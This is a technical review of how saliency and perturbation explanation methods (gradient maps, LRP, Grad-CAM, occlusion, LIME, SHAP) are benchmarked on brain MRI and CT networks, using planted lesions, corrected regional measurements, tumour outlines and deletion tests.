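Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how much maps depend on what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set the watermark was a clue, because 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had it. In another, half of each group had it, and in a third no image did. The networks trained with the clue used it, as their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern but 0.79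 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

The maps came from five backward methods, including integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LRP. For each map, Clark and colleagues divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

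Some of these scores may be accurate, since the networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermark did affect their output. But the maps couldn't show whether a network had learned the watermark as a shortcut. A bright tumour or a dark ventricle could get high scores in the same way. The study used photographs and tested only backward methods, so it is weaker evidence about brain scans and no evidence about occlusion or LIME.

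A fair test of an explanation method needs a case in which researchers already know which part of the image the network must have used. They can add artificial lesions to images and train a network to recognise them, so that the correct location is known to the pixel. However, the network then learns to detect artificial patterns, which may be easier to find than real disease. Alternatively, they can leave the scans unaltered and train the network to predict a number that depends on only one brain region. They then also have to show that the network can't predict that number from the rest of the brain.

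### Planted lesions

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, used 60,000 images of 140 × 192 pixels. Half of the experiment used slices of real MRI scans as the background, and the other half used smooth random noise cut to the shape of a brain. Images in one class had no lesions, while those in the other had two round artificial lesions, each 10 pixels wide, in the upper half of the brain. A network with eight convolutional layers classified 98.3 per cent of the noise images and 94.2 per cent of the MRI slices correctly, averaged over three training runs.

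Budding and colleagues then compared eight backward methods on 200 images with lesions. They found that the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random lesion pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, made almost every method look better than it was, because the lesions cover only about 160 of 26,880 pixels. If a map ranked 5 per cent of the background above every lesion pixel and the rest below, the area would still be 0.95, although the 1,300 highest-scoring pixels would all be wrong. Average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked pixels are correct, would be about 0.05.

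By the stricter measures, the plain gradient did well on both MRI and noise backgrounds. LRP with its basic rule did well on MRI slices but less well on noise. Guided backpropagation and two other methods mostly reproduced the background. On some slices without lesions, the plain gradient and basic LRP highlighted spots that looked like lesions. For the gradient this isn't necessarily an error, because a derivative can be large wherever a small change in the tissue would shift the network's output toward "lesion".

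Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, made the task harder by putting lesions in both classes. They used slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five artificial lesions to each. The lesions resembled the bright spots that appear in ageing white matter, and the network had to decide whether they were round or irregular. They measured roundness as 4π times the area divided by the squared perimeter, which is 1 for a circle. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

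One study scored each map by its precision. If the lesions in a slice cover n pixels, precision is the share of the map's n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a lesion. The study tested seven backward methods, including GradientSHAP, on 2,371 slices that all the networks had classified correctly. Precision differed greatly between methods on the same network. Every method's precision also ranged from very good to very poor across slices, so its average is a poor guide to whether one patient's map is right.

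A network's earlier training also affected its maps. Some networks had first learned to recognise everyday photographs, and others to tell men's brain scans from women's. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans gave better maps with every method.

Both studies treat every lesion as part of the correct answer, but the network may not need them all. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, one irregular lesion is enough to classify a slice. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network uses one, an accurate map could have a precision as low as 0.25. Occlusion could score every lesion near zero in either study, as it does for the two hippocampi when one alone is enough.

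Oliveira and colleagues used GradientSHAP with a single black reference image, so the method estimates nearly the same quantity as integrated gradients with a black reference. Their results therefore provide little evidence about KernelSHAP or permutation sampling.

LIME has been tested on these lesions once, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They used 7,500 of the slices, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels and divided into superpixels. They introduced PatternLocal, which adjusts LIME's coefficients to discount suppressor variables (inputs that only help the network cancel noise). In their two example slices, PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did, and they conclude that it outperformed the existing methods on this dataset. These results don't show how LIME compares with gradient maps.

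Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on images with known lesions, which nobody can do for a real diagnosis, so LIME would probably do worse in practice. LIME's superpixels limit how well its maps can match the lesions. If a superpixel of 300 pixels contains a lesion of 60, at most a fifth of the superpixel's score can fall inside the lesion. Other researchers could repeat the comparison with units other than superpixels, since *EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing explanation methods, includes the dataset.

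### A target that depends on one region

Siegel and colleagues did not alter the scans. They used scans from 45,760 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ten standard measurements that software had already extracted from the scans. These were the brightness of the pallidum and putamen, the volumes of the hippocampus, caudate, lateral ventricle and brain stem, the thickness of two areas of cortex and the surface area of two others.

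The raw measurements are no use as a test, because brain regions vary together. A network asked for the volume of the left hippocampus could estimate it partly from the size of the ventricles. If a map then highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the method had made a mistake. Siegel and colleagues therefore removed the variation that each measurement shares with the rest of the brain:

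1. Collect many related measurements (99 for the deep structures, 444 for the cortex) and leave out everything that describes the target region. For the left hippocampus, this also excludes the right one.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the main patterns in which these measurements vary together across people.
3. Predict the target measurement from the strongest patterns with a linear regression, and keep only the part that the regression can't predict.
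4. Increase the number of patterns until a map of the correlations between the target and each voxel's intensity shows a signal confined to the region. The researchers judged this by eye.

The remainder, which they call a corrected measurement, is how much larger, thicker or brighter a region is than expected from the rest of the brain.

They then checked that a network needed the region to make its predictions. They set the region and a margin around it to zero in every scan, trained a new network on the altered scans and measured R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. The table also gives the proportion of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the region.

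| Corrected measurement | R², whole scan | R², region blanked | Correlated voxels inside region, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% | 100% |
| Putamen brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 16% | 97% |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% | 90% |
| Caudate volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 8% | 60% |
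| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.41 | 0.00 | 6% | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.46 | 0.00 | 13% | 96% |
| Lateral ventricle volume | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% | 97% |
| Brain stem volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% | 45% |

For nine of the ten measurements, the network could predict almost nothing without the region. The exception was brain stem volume, for which R² fell only to 0.31. The rest of the scan still carried information about that volume, so scores outside the brain stem aren't necessarily wrong. The two thickness measurements are also less clear-cut tests than the others, because 40 to 48 per cent of the voxels correlated with them lay outside the region.

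The paper gives the blanked margin as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another, and the difference matters. A 20 mm margin around the pallidum would also remove the putamen and much of the thalamus. The check would then show only that the answer couldn't come from tissue more than 2 cm away. Siegel and colleagues seem to rely on this weaker conclusion when they define false positives.

### Scoring the maps

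The benchmark trained a 50-layer convolutional network for each measurement and explained its outputs with backward methods. Siegel and colleagues scored the maps in three ways:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the correct region: Σ|R_i| over the voxels in the region, divided by Σ|R_i| over all voxels. They enlarged the region by 2 mm because its border carries information about its volume.
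- The true positive rate is the share of maps in which the correct region is among the three highest-scoring regions. A region's score is the 99th percentile of its voxels' scores, which keeps a few stray voxels from deciding the ranking.
- The false positive rate is the share of maps with a clearly misplaced high score. They enlarged the region by 2 cm and took the 99th percentile of the scores inside this area. Any higher score outside it counted as a false positive.

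Relevance mass accuracy depends on the size of the region. A map with the same score everywhere has an accuracy equal to the region's share of the volume, so a value of 0.2 could be excellent for the pallidum and poor for the cerebral white matter. The true positive rate is easier to interpret. With about 100 regions in the ranking, a random order would put the correct one in the top three about 3 per cent of the time. The false positive rate doesn't measure how much of a map is wrong, since one small misplaced spot counts as much as a dozen of them.

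The table covers the eight measurements other than the ventricle and the brain stem. The LRP columns show two of the four rule sets in the benchmark. These two differ only in the first layer, where the "flat" version spreads relevance evenly over the input voxels.

| Corrected measurement | True positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM (last layer) | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, LRP (flat) |
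|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum brightness | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Putamen brightness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Caudate volume | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
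| Gyrus rectus area | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

SmoothGrad found the correct region in 99 to 100 per cent of cases, and Grad-CAM in 0 to 84 per cent. Coarse resolution explains only part of Grad-CAM's failure. Using feature maps from an earlier, finer layer raised its rate for the hippocampus from 6 to 65 per cent but lowered it for the caudate from 84 to 8 per cent. The two earliest layers did poorly throughout.

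Of these eight measurements, the two thicknesses had the most correlated voxels outside the region. LRP's false positive rates were also highest for these two, and SmoothGrad's was highest for one of them, the thickness of the postcentral gyrus. Some of those false positives may therefore reflect real information. SmoothGrad also outperformed LRP and Grad-CAM when Siegel and colleagues repeated the benchmark with a different network, DenseNet-121.

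### Artificial diseases, lesions and brain age

Real diseases usually affect several regions, so Siegel and colleagues also combined pairs of corrected measurements into two artificial diseases. In the first, a person counted as a patient if the area of the gyrus rectus was above the 60th percentile and the volume of the caudate was at or below the 40th. In the second, the criteria were a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. They excluded everyone between the two percentiles on either measurement, which left about 29,000 people for each disease. The correct answer for each disease was both of its regions together.

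The networks diagnosed these diseases with accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80. Only a quarter of the people were patients, so always answering "healthy" would give an accuracy of about 0.75. The networks had therefore learned only part of the rule. If a network had mostly learned one of the two regions, its map should show mostly that region, but such a map would score lower on the benchmark.

For a clinical target, they trained a network to estimate the volume of white-matter lesions, which appear bright on T2 FLAIR MRI scans. Its R² was 0.93. The correct answer was each person's own lesions, as outlined by a computer program. SmoothGrad located the lesions best, although its maps of individual people were less precise than its maps for the single regions. The paper describes no masking check for this task. Lesions become more common with age, so the network could have relied partly on other signs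 of ageing, which makes the lesions a less secure answer than the corrected measurements.

The last task was predicting brain age, for which nobody knows the correct regions. For each of 1,172 healthy people, Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 regions by score and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that a large earlier study had linked to ageing. A random ranking would match about 17 per cent. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped strongly with the list, but the paper acknowledges that this overlap measures plausibility.

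### Photographs reverse the ranking

Siegel and colleagues suspected that LRP and Grad-CAM did badly because their developers had designed and tuned them for photographs. To test this, they applied the same methods to 7,769 photographs from ImageNet and used the outline of the main object as the correct answer. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM placing a large share of their scores inside the object and SmoothGrad doing worse.

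Siegel and colleagues give plausible reasons for this. Grad-CAM relies on the last layer, which in a photograph classifier represents whole objects, but a lesion is only a patch of unusually bright voxels. Popular LRP rules favour sharp edges, and the sharpest edges in a brain scan surround the ventricles and the brain stem. These rules also discard or weaken negative contributions. That does little harm when a network detects cats, but it may distort an estimate of volume, where evidence for a smaller value matters as much as evidence for a larger one. Input times gradient, which is LRP with its most basic rule, did well on brain scans, so Siegel and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of rules rather than to relevance propagation itself.

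The photograph and brain-scan tests differed in more than the type of image. The photograph networks chose between classes, while most of the brain networks estimated a number. The researchers kept only positive scores and cut each map at the 95th percentile for photographs, but used absolute values and the 99th percentile for brain scans. An object's outline is also an uncertain guide to which pixels a network used, because the network may recognise a ship partly by the water. The reversal is good evidence that success on photographs doesn't carry over to brain scans, but these tests don't show what caused it.

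### Opposite maps for multiple sclerosis

The choice of method can also reverse a clinical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age from the T2 scans of healthy people. They then compared its maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis to its maps for healthy people of similar age, sex and background. Such networks usually overestimate the age of people with multiple sclerosis, and the maps should show why.

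According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles added more to the predicted age in patients than in healthy people, but according to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and input times gradient, it added less. A doctor would conclude from the first three methods that the network mistakes enlarged ventricles for ageing, and from the other three that it has learned to discount them. The methods also disagreed on a second network trained from different starting weights.

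Siegel and colleagues say that both accounts can't be true. The SmoothGrad and LRP results alone don't establish this, because saturation can make a gradient small where a contribution is large. But DeepLIFT, which largely avoids saturation, gave the same result as SmoothGrad, so saturation is unlikely to explain the disagreement. LRP's account of multiple sclerosis is less credible, since LRP also produced many false positives near the ventricles in the tests with a known answer.

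### Smoothing, thresholds and brain-wide effects

Before scoring a brain map, Siegel and colleagues took absolute values, blurred the map with a 4 mm filter, scaled it by its 99th percentile and removed all values below that percentile. Blurring helps SmoothGrad, whose raw maps are speckled, more than Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. The cut-off helps any method that gives the correct region strong scores and scatters weak ones over the rest of the brain.

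They tried five cut-offs, from none to the 99th percentile, and chose the 99th because it gave the best scores in nearly every case. The ranking stayed the same when they used the best cut-off for each method and task, which answers the objection that a single cut-off unfairly favoured SmoothGrad. This doesn't show how the methods compare without a cut-off, and a map that keeps 1 per cent of its voxels can't show how much the network used the other 99 per cent.

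A network that predicts hippocampal volume corrected for brain size has to estimate brain size from tissue outside the hippocampus. Suppose the corrected volume is c = h − 0.8·g, where h is the raw hippocampal volume and g is overall brain size, both in standard deviations from the average. A person with h = 1 and g = 1.5 has c = −0.2. If the network predicts this correctly, replacing the hippocampus with average tissue changes the output by 1.0, and replacing everything else changes it by 1.2. An accurate removal map therefore has a relevance mass accuracy of 1.0/2.2, or 0.45, and the benchmark counts the other 55 per cent as error.

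The masking check can't detect this. Without the hippocampus, g alone carries no information about c, so R² falls to zero, although the network relies on g whenever the hippocampus is present. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the point and argue that in medicine a map should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable, but it is a choice about the purpose of maps, and a method that faithfully reported the network's use of the other regions would still score lower.

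The objection could explain some of LRP's false positives, since a network could reasonably use the ventricles to judge the overall state of a brain. It hardly explains the failures of Grad-CAM, which almost never found the putamen or the insular gyrus, although the network needed both. Even for LRP, the four rule sets gave false positive rates from 0.11 to 0.45 for the pallidum on the same network. The network uses the ventricles in the same way whichever rule set is applied, so much of that variation must come from the rules.

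### What this implies for occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Siegel and colleagues benchmarked SmoothGrad, input times gradient, guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation (a relative of LRP), LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM. They did not test occlusion, LIME or SHAP, so their results can't show whether gradient maps are better or worse than perturbation methods.

The DeepLIFT result is the closest to evidence about SHAP. DeepSHAP with the average scan as its only reference is nearly the same calculation, so it would probably do about as well. This inference doesn't extend to KernelSHAP or permutation sampling, which don't use a backward pass.

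Occlusion by atlas region would probably find the correct region for most of the corrected measurements, because the networks couldn't predict them without that region. The masking check is a kind of occlusion, but it trains a new network on the altered scans, so it doesn't show how many other regions would also score highly if blanked in a network that has never seen a blank region. The false positive rate of occlusion is therefore unknown, and it would depend on the value that replaces the blanked voxels.

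The choice of units would affect the result as much as the choice of method. Suppose the correct region has 4,000 voxels and lies entirely inside one occlusion cube 20 voxels wide, and only that cube gets a score. The cube has 8,000 voxels, so relevance mass accuracy can't exceed about 0.5, even though occlusion has found the right place. With a cube 40 voxels wide, the limit is 0.06. Occlusion by atlas region could reach 1 on the same network, partly because its units would match the regions defined as correct.

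The corrected measurements would also be an easy test in one respect, because each depends on a single structure and the evidence isn't duplicated elsewhere. The artificial diseases require two regions at once. Neither covers the case in which either of two regions is enough, where occlusion fails. In a companion paper, Siegel and colleagues suggest building such targets, in which different regions could drive the result in different people, but they haven't done so.

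As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have added occlusion, LIME or sampled SHAP values to this benchmark. The University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a 2026–2028 project, is meant to test explanation methods on the same kind of target across several network designs, but its summary doesn't name them. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) includes LIME, a gradient version of SHAP and occlusion, but it compares maps with tumour outlines, which show where the disease is, not what the network used.

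## Comparisons using tumour outlines and deletion tests

Direct comparisons of occlusion, LIME and SHAP with gradient maps come mostly from studies of brain tumours. Experts can outline a tumour, so researchers can check whether a map's high scores fall inside the outline. Some researchers also delete the highest-scoring parts of the scan and measure how much worse the network performs. The method that does best on one check often does not do best on the other, even for the same network.

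### Two yardsticks

Researchers measure overlap with an outline in several ways. If X is the set of pixels that a map highlights and Y the set inside the outline:

- The Dice score is 2|X∩Y| / (|X| + |Y|).
- Intersection over union is |X∩Y| / |X∪Y|.
- The share of the map's total score inside the outline is the same calculation as relevance mass accuracy.
- The pointing game is the percentage of images in which the single highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline.

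If a map highlights all 400 pixels of a tumour and 400 pixels elsewhere, its Dice score is 0.67 and its intersection over union is 0.5. Both measures need a cut-off that separates highlighted pixels from the rest.

Measures that ignore the size of the highlighted area are easy to misread. Munroe and colleagues describe a study of bleeding on head CT scans in which Grad-CAM heatmaps covered 78 per cent of the points that neuroradiologists had marked as centres of bleeding. A heatmap covering three quarters of the brain would include about as many of these points by chance.

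A deletion test doesn't need an outline. It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or regions by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the highest-scoring ones and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking, recording the output (or the accuracy over many scans) after each step.
4. Repeat this in random order and compare the two curves.

Suppose a scan has four parts and the network gives a probability of 0.9. Deleting the parts in the order the map ranks them lowers it to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while a random order lowers it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The average height of the probability curve is 0.30 for the map and 0.575 for the random order, so the map beats chance by 0.275.

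Overlap with tumour outlines measures plausibility, and deletion tests are meant to measure faithfulness. The framework in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats these as separate properties that need separate tests.

### Five tools on glioma slices

Blake and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with four perturbation tools in 2023. They used MRI slices from 110 patients with low-grade glioma, a tumour of the brain's supporting cells, and a network that detected tumours with about 91 per cent accuracy. They kept the 1,370 slices with a tumour and dropped the 118 that the network had missed.

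Besides LIME and SHAP, Blake and colleagues tested RISE and ReX. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. ReX is the two-dimensional predecessor of the search for sufficient tissue that Navaratnarajah and colleagues used on strokes. Blake and colleagues left every tool at its default settings except for the number of altered copies, which they set to 2,000.

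| Tool | Dice score | Penalised score | Separate areas highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |

The penalised score is the average of the Dice score, the similarity in size between the highlighted area and the tumour, and the closeness of their centres. A highlighted area of the right size in the wrong place can therefore score more than a third without touching the tumour. RISE scores higher than LIME on this measure but lower on plain Dice.

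ReX's win should be treated with some caution because one of the researchers, Hana Chockler, co-developed ReX, and because the scoring procedure resembles it. Grad-CAM, SHAP and RISE don't produce a highlighted area with a definite border, so Blake and colleagues made one by adding pixels in order of score until the network, shown only those pixels, again reported a tumour. They describe this as similar to the way ReX builds its own areas.

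The study is more useful for its explanations of why LIME and SHAP did badly. LIME's software cut each slice into about 40 segments, which were mostly larger than the relevant anatomy and didn't follow its boundaries. Blake and colleagues also cite a study of tissue slides in which LIME gave different results for the same image and random seed, probably because the seed didn't control every random step in the program.

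SHAP used Owen values, so its maps couldn't be finer than the smallest group of pixels. They usually included the tumour, but also many patches far from it. The maps also depended on the size of the blur SHAP used as its replacement value. For some slices, no altered copy changed the diagnosis, and the SHAP map was zero everywhere.

Blake and colleagues also suspected that the network treated eyeballs as signs of cancer. If it did, a faithful map would score lower for highlighting the eyes.

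### Sixteen methods on three-dimensional scans

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) made the broadest comparison, in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*. They trained a three-dimensional network to tell high-grade from lower-grade gliomas using four types of MRI scan per patient, and it reached 88 per cent accuracy. They explained its outputs with 16 methods and ran a deletion test, comparing the effect on accuracy with that of random deletion.

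They also built a test with a known answer by using a generative network to draw artificial tumours into two-dimensional slices, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. The tumour's shape on the contrast-enhanced T1 scan always matched the label, while its shape on the FLAIR scan matched only 70 per cent of the time. When the two scans contradicted each other, the trained network's prediction matched the shape on the contrast-enhanced scan in 99 per cent of cases, so a faithful map should highlight the tumour in that scan.

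The table gives most of the methods, ordered by the share of the score inside the real tumours.

| Method | Share inside real tumours | Deletion score | Share inside artificial tumours | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 3.8 |
| Input times gradient | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 2.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 6.8 |
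| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 62 |
| Occlusion by superpixel | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 74 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 2,018 |
| Plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion by sliding window | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 989 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 194 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 12 |
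| LIME | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 341 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

LIME had the best deletion score of all 16 methods but ranked fourteenth for the share of its attribution that fell inside real tumours. One explanation is that the network used tissue outside the outline and LIME found it. Another is that LIME found the places where blanking a superpixel disturbs the network most. Either could produce a good deletion score, so the score isn't evidence for one over the other.

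The two versions of occlusion differ more from each other than many gradient maps do. Replacing whole superpixels with zeros gave a deletion score of 0.30 and took 74 seconds, while sliding a window across the scan and filling it with random values gave 0.13 and took more than 16 minutes. The choice of region and replacement value mattered more here than the shared use of occlusion.

Of the tests that include occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values, the one on artificial tumours comes closest to having a known answer. Guided backpropagation did best, although it put less than half of its score (0.49) in the right place, and LIME and KernelSHAP scored below 0.1. But these results depended on the tumour's contour, and guided backpropagation tends to trace sharp contours whatever the network has learned, while LIME and KernelSHAP had to spread each score over a whole superpixel. Jin and colleagues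 conclude that none of the 16 methods met clinical requirements.

SmoothGrad ranked first in Siegel and colleagues' benchmark but second from last on the artificial tumours. Jin and colleagues processed the maps differently, discarding negative scores but keeping all the positive ones, however weak.

Six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, also rated how well the highlighted areas matched their own judgement. They barely agreed with one another (an agreement coefficient of 0.16, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and their ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.43, with the share of the score inside the tumour. Overlap with the tumour is therefore only a rough substitute for clinicians' opinions. It was also a poor way to detect wrong predictions, because the scores for correct and incorrect predictions fell in largely the same range.

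### Tumour slices in 2026

*A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* (Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on 24 maps each. The classifier was 98.9 per cent accurate on slices with one of three types of tumour or none.

| Method | Focus ratio | Drop after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.678 | 0.550 |
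| SHAP | 0.526 | 0.554 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.581 |

Alelyani and colleagues interpret the focus ratio as concentration on the tumour. They prefer Grad-CAM, whose maps looked compact, while SHAP's looked more diffuse and LIME's more fragmented. The deletion scores are too close to rank the methods. If the drop had a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, the standard error of an average over 24 maps would be 0.04, larger than the 0.031 gap between LIME and Grad-CAM.

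The focus ratio shows a clearer gap, but it may not measure overlap with an expert's outline. The slices come from a public collection of about 7,000 images, and only those from one older dataset have such outlines.

That finding comes from *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026), which traced the images in a later release of the collection back to their sources. Asare recovered expert outlines for 165 test images, in which the tumour covered 1.6 per cent of the image on average. Asare then compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 40 of these images, using six networks. The occlusion method blanked each of 196 square patches in turn. In these 40 images, about 2.1 per cent of the score would fall inside the tumour by chance.

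| Network | Grad-CAM score inside tumour | Occlusion score inside tumour | Grad-CAM score inside brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 11.0% | 6.5% | 98.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 9.6% | 3.8% | 91.6% |
| Swin-V2-S | 6.4% | 2.7% | 96.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.1% | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 49.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 1.3% | 8.5% | 40.4% |

Grad-CAM did better on four of the six networks and occlusion on two. Two of the networks are convolutional and four are transformers. For three of the transformers, Grad-CAM put about half or more of its score outside the brain, but blanking everything outside the brain lowered their accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. This suggests that Grad-CAM was unfaithful to these networks, not just that they used unexpected regions. Grad-CAM's good results on convolutional networks are therefore a poor guide to its performance on the transformers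 that are now common.

Asare also scored LIME, but on only 20 images, with 300 altered copies of each. The share of LIME's score that fell inside the tumour was 1.7 to 3.0 times that expected by chance, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 times for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM reached more than five times chance on the two convolutional networks.

All these figures come from networks whose training data overlapped with the test set. More than a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data, and only 6 of the 165 outlined images had no duplicates and came from patients who did not appear in training. The networks may have recognised some images without relying much on the tumour.

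Other recent studies still compare maps by eye. Saranya and Suganya (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Post Hoc Interpretability Methods for Clinical Trust*, explained five networks with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP and found that all three methods highlighted the tumour. They take this agreement as confirmation that the networks relied on the tumour. But the methods also highlighted the tumour for a network that was only 62 per cent accurate over the three tumour types, compared with 91 per cent for the best network. Maps that highlight the tumour for both an accurate network and a much less accurate one give little information about how either reaches its diagnosis.

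### Head injury, stroke and brain activity

Outside tumours, a study of mild head injury tested occlusion on a three-dimensional network for CT scans. *Lightweight deep learning for medical imaging using MobileNetV2-based brain pathology classification* (Sattar, Alamro and colleagues, 2026) reports that occlusion located the relevant areas more sharply than Grad-CAM. Removing noise from the scans also moved the highlighted areas from scanner artefacts to brain tissue.

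Sharpness depends largely on the grid each method works on, and a sharp map can still be wrong. Blake and colleagues mention a brain MRI network whose last layer had only 3 × 3 × 3 positions for a scan of 120 × 120 × 120 voxels. Each position covers a cube 40 voxels wide, so a Grad-CAM map from that layer would be blurrier than occlusion with a cube of 20 voxels, regardless of which parts of the scan the network used.

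Occlusion is easier to apply when the image network is only one part of a larger model. *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction* (2025) describes a model that combines brain scans with clinical data, so the image network doesn't produce the final probabilities itself. The researchers had to derive a new version of Grad-CAM from an intermediate quantity, but for occlusion they only had to hide blocks of 18 × 18 × 4 voxels and record the change in the final probability.

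In functional MRI, researchers can compare explanations with conventional statistical maps of the areas that respond to a task. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack did this in their benchmark of explanation methods for mental state decoding, and found that the more faithful methods generally agreed less well with the statistical maps. Methods based on sensitivity, such as the plain gradient, agreed better with the maps, while methods that estimate each input's contribution were more faithful. A network can tell faces from other pictures by using only some of the areas that respond to faces, so a faithful explanation may leave out areas that the statistical map correctly includes.

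### A deletion test is also a perturbation

A deletion test starts by replacing the highest-scoring patch and recording the drop in output. Occlusion scores every patch by this same drop, so if both use the same patches and replacement value, no other ranking can produce a larger first drop than occlusion's, even if the replacement value is a poor choice.

Suppose a network recognises a tumour by a dark cyst but also reacts to the edges of any black square on bright tissue, and it gives a scan a tumour probability of 0.9. Covering the cyst with black lowers the probability only to 0.8, because the cyst was already nearly black, while covering a patch of healthy white matter lowers it to 0.5. Occlusion with black therefore ranks the white matter first, and a deletion test with black scores that ranking above a gradient map that correctly ranks the cyst first. If the test filled the covered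 regions with healthy tissue instead, covering the white matter would not change the probability and covering the cyst might lower it to 0.2, so the gradient map would score higher.

Jin and colleagues' results partly fit this objection. The three methods with the best deletion scores, LIME, permutation sampling and occlusion by superpixel, all work by replacing parts of the scan. But SmoothGrad came fourth, ahead of KernelSHAP, and occlusion by sliding window came thirteenth. The sliding window contained random values, while the study mostly used zeros elsewhere, and this mismatch could explain that method's low score.

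Another of their tests counts more clearly against the objection that a method wins just because its construction resembles the test. They calculated the Shapley value of each of the four scan types by setting whole scans to zero, and compared the resulting ranking with the one implied by each map. Permutation sampling also estimates Shapley values, but its average rank correlation with the Shapley ranking was only 0.47. Input times gradient had the highest, at 0.87.

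The simplest way to make a deletion test fairer is to repeat it with replacement values that none of the methods used, and to trust only a ranking that stays the same. Deleting many parts in sequence also helps, because it can expose errors that occlusion makes by covering only one patch at a time. If both hippocampi are atrophied and either alone is enough for a diagnosis, covering one barely changes the output, so occlusion ranks both near the bottom. The test then deletes them late, the output stays high until then, and occlusion gets a poor score.

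In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy, which is to replace the highest-scoring parts of every training and test scan, train a new network on the altered scans, and measure its accuracy. Because this network has learned from scans with patches in them, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information than a reaction to an unfamiliar black square. Siegel and colleagues' masking check works the same way for a single known region.

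Retraining creates other problems:

- The new network can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. If the original network relied on the left hippocampus, a network retrained without it can switch to the right one, and a correct map would appear to have failed.
- The shape of the deleted area can give away the answer. If a map marks irregular tumours accurately, deletion leaves an irregular hole, and the new network can read the grade from the hole.
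- Each method needs a map of every training scan. At the speeds that Jin and colleagues measured, occlusion by sliding window would take more than 11 days for 1,000 scans, before any retraining.

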